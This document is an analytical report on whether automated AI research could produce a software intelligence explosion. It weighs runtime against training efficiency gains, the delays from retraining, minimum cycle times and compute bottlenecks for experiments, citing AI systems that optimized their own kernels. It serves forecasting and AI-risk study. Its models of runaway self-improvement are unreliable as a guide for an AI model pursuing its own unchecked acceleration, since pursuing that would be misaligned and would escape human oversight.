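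Suppose a developer discovers a training efficiency gain and a runtime efficiency gain on the same day. Each would raise research labor by 50 percent, and the next training run starts at once and takes 100 days. By the end of that run, the runtime gain has added the equivalent of 50 days of work by the original workforce, while the training gain has added nothing. If a run had started the day before the discoveries and the developer let it finish, the training gain would take almost two full runs to arrive. The delay for fine-tuning and better tools falls in between, since they improve an existing model without a full run.

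### Gains that AI systems have already made

AI systems already improve both channels. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, made itself cheaper to run. Sol rewrote OpenAI's production kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. This and its other kernel work reduced the cost of serving users by 20 percent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens at a time for the large one to check in parallel, and raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 percent.

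If those two gains don't overlap, the same chips can generate about 1.4 times as many tokens, which is half a doubling of runtime efficiency. Only the small draft model needed new training.

Individual pieces of code can speed up much more. OpenAI found that on Jalapeño, its inference hardware, AI-written versions of selected model blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast in one production case study, with development time down from weeks to hours.

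Speeding up one part of a system helps the whole only in proportion to the time the system spends on that part. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that uses Gemini models to write programs and keeps the ones that score best. The agent sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel by 23 percent, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 percent and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which frees chips for any use without retraining a model.

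Code that experts have worked on less has more room for speedups. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which covers the agent's following year, the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The software company Schrödinger used it to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast in both training and use.

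Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model gets the same code for training a small AI model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold result is not a reason to expect the same gain in a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast improvement at this kind of work.

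Nearly all of these gains come from making existing computations faster, where a test gives a clear result within minutes or hours. The gains are weaker evidence about new learning methods, which a developer can fully test only by training models.

### Spending part of each gain on shorter training runs

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens when every improvement has to wait for training. It treats AI progress as two steps, in which the developer first improves its software and then trains a new model with it.

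Forethought starts from a rough estimate that, if training took no time, software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Because training does take time, the developer also has to halve the length of its training runs, or training will take up a growing share of each cycle. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally able model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Doubling the pace then takes six software doublings instead of five.

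By the same reasoning, any number N becomes N + 1. If progress would have accelerated without retraining, it still accelerates with retraining, but more slowly. The next table shows how much longer the model takes to reach infinity with retraining, assuming that the first doubling takes equally long with or without it.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | With retraining | Extra time |
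|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71 percent |
| 2 | 3 | 42 percent |
| 5 | 6 | 19 percent |
| 20 | 21 | 5 percent |

Retraining therefore matters most in the most extreme scenarios. Five doublings is already a fairly fast case. Davidson and Houlden get about the same number from an r of 2.5, but their median r of 1.2 implies 20 doublings, in which case retraining hardly matters.

Treating the two steps as sequential is pessimistic, since a developer can keep improving its software during a training run. But the analysis also assumes that the developer can keep all its chips busy as training runs get shorter. If limits on parallel computation prevent this, retraining could slow an explosion much more, according to Forethought.

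The N + 1 rule also assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress gradually sped up. Forethought uses a spreadsheet model to look at a sudden start, in which a developer has just trained the first AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the first version, the developer then uses half of the training chips to search for better algorithms and half to keep retraining the model. In the second, it uses all of the chips for the search, and each improvement takes effect at once. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

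| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The rows also differ in their initial software doubling time, from six weeks in the first row to about two weeks in the last. If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or runtime and post-training gains are large.

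The retraining model leaves out those runtime and post-training gains. Forethought notes that the version without retraining suits improvements such as better prompts, better tools and storing parameters in fewer bits, so the columns can also represent the two channels. With equal returns to research, a loop driven by runtime gains would run two to three times as fast as one driven by pretraining gains.

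Equal returns are unlikely, however. The rough estimates in the previous section put the returns to runtime research alone below 1. If so, the faster loop would start first but die out, and a lasting explosion would depend on training gains, which arrive more slowly.

### Retraining in the larger simulation

Davidson and Houlden add the N + 1 rule to their simulation. In the formula for how doubling times change, they replace the exponent, x = p × (1/r − 1), with x ÷ (1 + |x|), which is closer to zero. With r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last instead of 88 percent. If r is 0.5, progress slows down, but each doubling takes only 17 percent longer than the last instead of 23 percent, because the developer now has time for longer runs.

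| | With retraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57 percent | 56 percent |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 19 percent | 17 percent |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 14 percent | 12 percent |

Retraining seems to make a large explosion slightly more likely. This may be chance, but the new retraining rule could also be the cause. Because r falls over time in the simulation, progress eventually slows even in runs that begin by accelerating, and the rule makes that slowdown milder.

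A three-month training run could still matter to a developer despite the small difference, because Davidson and Houlden assume that their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time, and the variant changes only how the pace evolves afterwards. To keep up the simulation's median starting pace of 11 days per doubling, software would have to double about eight times during a three-month training run through runtime and post-training gains alone. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6's work on its own kernels and draft model supplied about half of one doubling.

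### Why a minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth

Models that reach infinity assume that the feedback loop can speed up without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether such growth is possible.

Each trip around the loop improves software by a finite amount. To reach infinity by a certain date, a developer would have to complete infinitely many trips before then. If no trip can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and software is still finite at the end of it, however large each improvement was. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

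- The lengths of all the trips add up to a finite total.
- The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the trips take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on. Their total length is infinite, so software never reaches infinity in finite time, even if each trip improves it by an enormous factor. If the trips shrink slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, their total length is finite. Software then reaches infinity in finite time, even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to it.

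A fixed three-month cycle shows how this changes the law of motion. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, so r is 2, and suppose the starting workforce would double software in three months if the workforce did not improve. In the middle column below, each gain improves the workforce at once. In the last column, the workforce stays the same during each cycle and receives all of that cycle's gains at the end.

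| Months | Software level, gains take effect at once | Software level, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 6 | 34 | 5 |
| 9 | Infinite since month 7.2 | 19 |
| 12 | | 146 |
| 15 | | 5,300 |

With the fixed cycle, software never becomes infinite, but growth still accelerates, from one doubling in the first cycle to more than five in the fifth. The explosion condition therefore still determines whether growth accelerates or fizzles. If the developer could make each cycle 20 percent shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into 15 months, and infinite growth would be possible again. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles could keep shrinking like this, so he expects them to reach a minimum length.

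The minimum cycle time is much shorter for runtime gains. A developer can write, test and install a kernel in days or even hours, while a pretraining loop takes months. A loop with one-day cycles would stay close to the middle column for the first six months if its returns were this high. Ord's examples range even more widely, from seconds for improving the program that gives a model its tools and instructions to decades for replacing the machines that make chips.

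Short loops are limited because they improve only a small part of the system. Ord expects an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own supporting program to make some gains and then stall, because the model itself stays the same. Runtime research on one finished model should also stall as the remaining waste runs out. A new model can make further gains possible, but OpenAI says that each new model family still needs new kernels and its own optimizations, so some of the work has to start again. Runtime gains could plausibly come in a burst after each training run, with the length of the runs setting the longer-term pace.

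If each cycle improves software by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to speed up while cycles get shorter, settle into a fast exponential once they reach their minimum length, and finally level off as AI approaches its limits. This could still be dangerous, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

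### Neither channel supplies enough compute for experiments

Even if the number of automated researchers grows overnight, they still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Runtime gains can free chips for experiments, but only chips that were running researchers. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to run automated researchers and half for experiments. If runtime efficiency doubles, it can run the same number of researchers on half as many chips and use the freed chips to increase experiment compute by 50 percent. Even an infinite runtime gain would only double experiment compute.

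Beyond that, the developer would need extra researchers to make up for missing experiments, perhaps by designing them better or choosing them more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure how far this is possible. Whitfill and Wu use the same measure as Tadepalli, the elasticity of substitution σ, but apply it to research compute and labor instead of to different tasks. Once AI copies can replace human researchers, the condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ:

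- If σ is above 1, extra labor can replace compute, and the usual condition applies, λ > β.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, compute limits research input however many researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software improves.

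Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion.

The data cover four AI companies, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices, because companies that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The basic version, which measures research compute in raw operations, gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), meaning that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2.58 percent rise in research compute per employee.

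The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. Operations became cheaper over the period, but frontier models grew so fast that one near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a rising share on compute, as they would if labor could not replace those experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

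| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1 too. The evidence that labor can replace raw compute is therefore less secure than the main estimate suggests.

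The near-frontier estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They say the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

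Acceleration does not always end early when σ is below 1. If labor and compute start out equally important, unlimited labor alone could raise research input twofold with a σ of 0.5, fivefold with 0.7 and about 300-fold with 0.89. At 0.89, an explosion could go a long way before a lack of experiments stopped it, but at zero, adding researchers alone could not start one.

### When a training gain buys more experiments

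Better training methods reduce the compute that experiments need, but whether this solves the problem depends on how the developer uses the gain. Suppose a developer's research compute is a third of what its frontier training run uses. A tenfold gain in training efficiency lets it train a model that would previously have needed ten times the compute. If it does so, an experiment near the new frontier also needs ten times as much effective compute as before, which cancels out the gain. The developer's research compute is still enough for only a third of a frontier run.

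The developer could instead stop scaling up its models. A run that reaches the old level of ability would now take a tenth of the compute, and the same research budget would cover more than three such runs. The developer could collect improvements at this scale and later combine them in one large run.

Suppose experiments at a fixed level of ability remain useful, and σ is close to zero, so research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions. Each doubling of research input then leads to r_training doublings in the number of experiments researchers can run, and r_runtime + c × r_training doublings in labor. Research can grow only as fast as the slower of the two, so an explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1. Rapid runtime gains could not make up for an r_training below 1, because researchers would have too few experiments to run. The previous section's rough estimates of r_training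 from OpenAI's growth were 0.89 and 1.21, on either side of that threshold. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier instead, training gains do not increase their number, so even a high r_training would not be enough.

There is some historical reason to doubt that software progress needs a growing number of frontier-scale experiments. Davidson and Houlden point out that developers have not been able to run more of these experiments as their compute has grown, because frontier training runs have grown too. Software has still kept improving. But developers were also hiring quickly and running many more small experiments over the same period, so we can't infer from this how much faster progress would be with more researchers and a fixed stock of chips.

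Better researchers may be able to learn more from small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their model. If a developer can reliably predict the result of a frontier run from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful tests. They treat the factor as fixed, so it does not affect the explosion condition. If each new generation of AI predicted better than the last, the number of useful experiments could grow without new chips. That improvement would probably have to come through the training channel, since extra copies of the same model would make the same predictions. Better prediction would also be hardest to achieve for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.
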